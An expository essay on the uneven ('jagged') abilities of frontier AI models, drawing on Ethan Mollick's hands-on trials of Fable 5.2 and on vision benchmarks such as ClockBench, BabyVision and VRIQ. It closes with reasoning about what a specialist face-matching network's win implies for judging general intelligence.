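Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, which leaves out physical work and most dealings with other people. He judges that Fable is "almost" AGI by this standard. He calls it jagged, meaning that it is far better at some tasks than at others that seem no harder to people.

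In one trial he asked Fable to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a games console. As far as he could tell, no instructions for this existed. Fable read the code that controls the keyboard, worked out how to set the colours and read the knob, and wrote six playable games on its first attempt.

In another, he asked for a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would use the agendas of 201 local governments to tell equipment sellers about upcoming public works. Mollick thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them little in return.

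The gaps showed most clearly when Mollick asked Fable to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless. When he told it to make something beautiful, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident explanations of why a poem's rhythm mattered that took no account of what Auden had written. Each problem took minutes to fix, but Fable had detected none of them. Mollick finds it hard to tell whether such cases show a weakness in the model, a difference in taste, or his own failure to say what he wanted.

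These are one person's trials, with no scoring rule. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a more systematic test that supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capability.

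### Circles, clocks and children's puzzles

Mollick's trials and ARC-AGI-3 provide little evidence of how well these models see. The screens in ARC-AGI-3 are coarse grids of colour, which a program can receive as a table of numbers. Several groups have therefore built vision tests that need almost no knowledge.

In *Vision Language Models Are Blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues tested four leading models on drawings of simple shapes, with questions such as whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, and which letter in a word is circled. The models averaged 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78%. The researchers expected humans to score 100% but did not measure this, though few people would doubt it. In another example of a shortcut, the models tended to answer five when counting interlocking circles, probably because the Olympic logo has five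 rings.

That test is now nearly used up. By early 2026 Alibaba was reporting scores above 90% for its Qwen3.5 models.

Reading analog clocks stayed difficult for longer. For ClockBench (2025), Alek Safar designed 180 clock faces, some with Roman numerals, mirrored dials or unusual hands, and asked models to read the time or work out what it would be after a change. A few clocks showed impossible times, which the model had to point out. People read 89% of the clocks correctly, while the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13%. When people were wrong, they were typically off by about three minutes, while the best model was typically off by about an hour. The 2026 AI Index put the best model at about 50%, a large gain in well under a year but still far below people.

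BabyVision, a benchmark from January 2026, has 388 items that test abilities children develop early, such as following one line through a tangle, spotting a small difference between two shapes, and counting blocks in a pile. The items are meant to be unsolvable by first turning the picture into words. Adults averaged 94%. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model, scored just under 50%, below a group of six-year-olds.

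None of these scores covers the models of late 2026. *VRIQ* (2026) provides a somewhat more recent comparison on visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It groups the puzzles into five categories and separates three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 17 others.

| | Lowest category for the three newest models | Their highest category | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
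| 17 other models | 28.1% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| Three newest models | 34.6% | 72.2% | 53.1% |

The newest models doubled the average score, but they gained 46 points in one category and only about six in another. Progress at vision seems to be uneven even within one kind of test, so a model that has learned to count circles may still be unable to work out how a shape would look when rotated. A fair score for these models would probably be above the zero GPT-5 got for visual reasoning in 2025, but below full marks.

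### General, and poor with faces

A model can therefore be very good at mathematics and poor at a visual task that a child finds easy. It can also do worse than a tiny specialist model at the specialist's own task. General-purpose models have done so when reading printed text, and the openly available ones have done so when matching faces. Even if Astra also lost to a face network with a thousandth of its weights, it would still solve research-level mathematics problems and learn unfamiliar games, which the face network could not do.

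A person can lack one of the abilities that most educated adults have and still be generally intelligent. Oliver Sacks, who had prosopagnosia, is one example. Another is the French mathematician Bernard Morin, who lost his sight at the age of six and later helped to show how a sphere can be turned inside out, a problem that sighted mathematicians struggle to picture. Hendrycks and colleagues base their scheme on the abilities of most educated adults, and under it Morin would have scored zero for vision and at most 90% overall.

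Similar arithmetic applies to a failure. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is general. She gives a specialist face network an 80% chance of beating the model if it is general and a 95% chance if it is not. When the face network wins, her estimate falls only to about 46%, because she expected that result in either case.

A general model losing to a face-matching program is much weaker evidence than the whole field failing to build such a program would have been. The program's success shows that the methods work, and the general model's developers may have had no reason to train it on faces. Some developers have a reason not to, because a chatbot that can identify strangers threatens privacy.

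Failures by one model across many visual tasks would also be more informative than failure at one. If a model misread clocks, lost track of lines and could not tell which of two shapes was rotated, the likely cause would be a shared weakness in how it processes images. This weakness would matter a great deal to a company that wanted the model to inspect welds or guide a robot, and much less to one that wanted it to check contracts.
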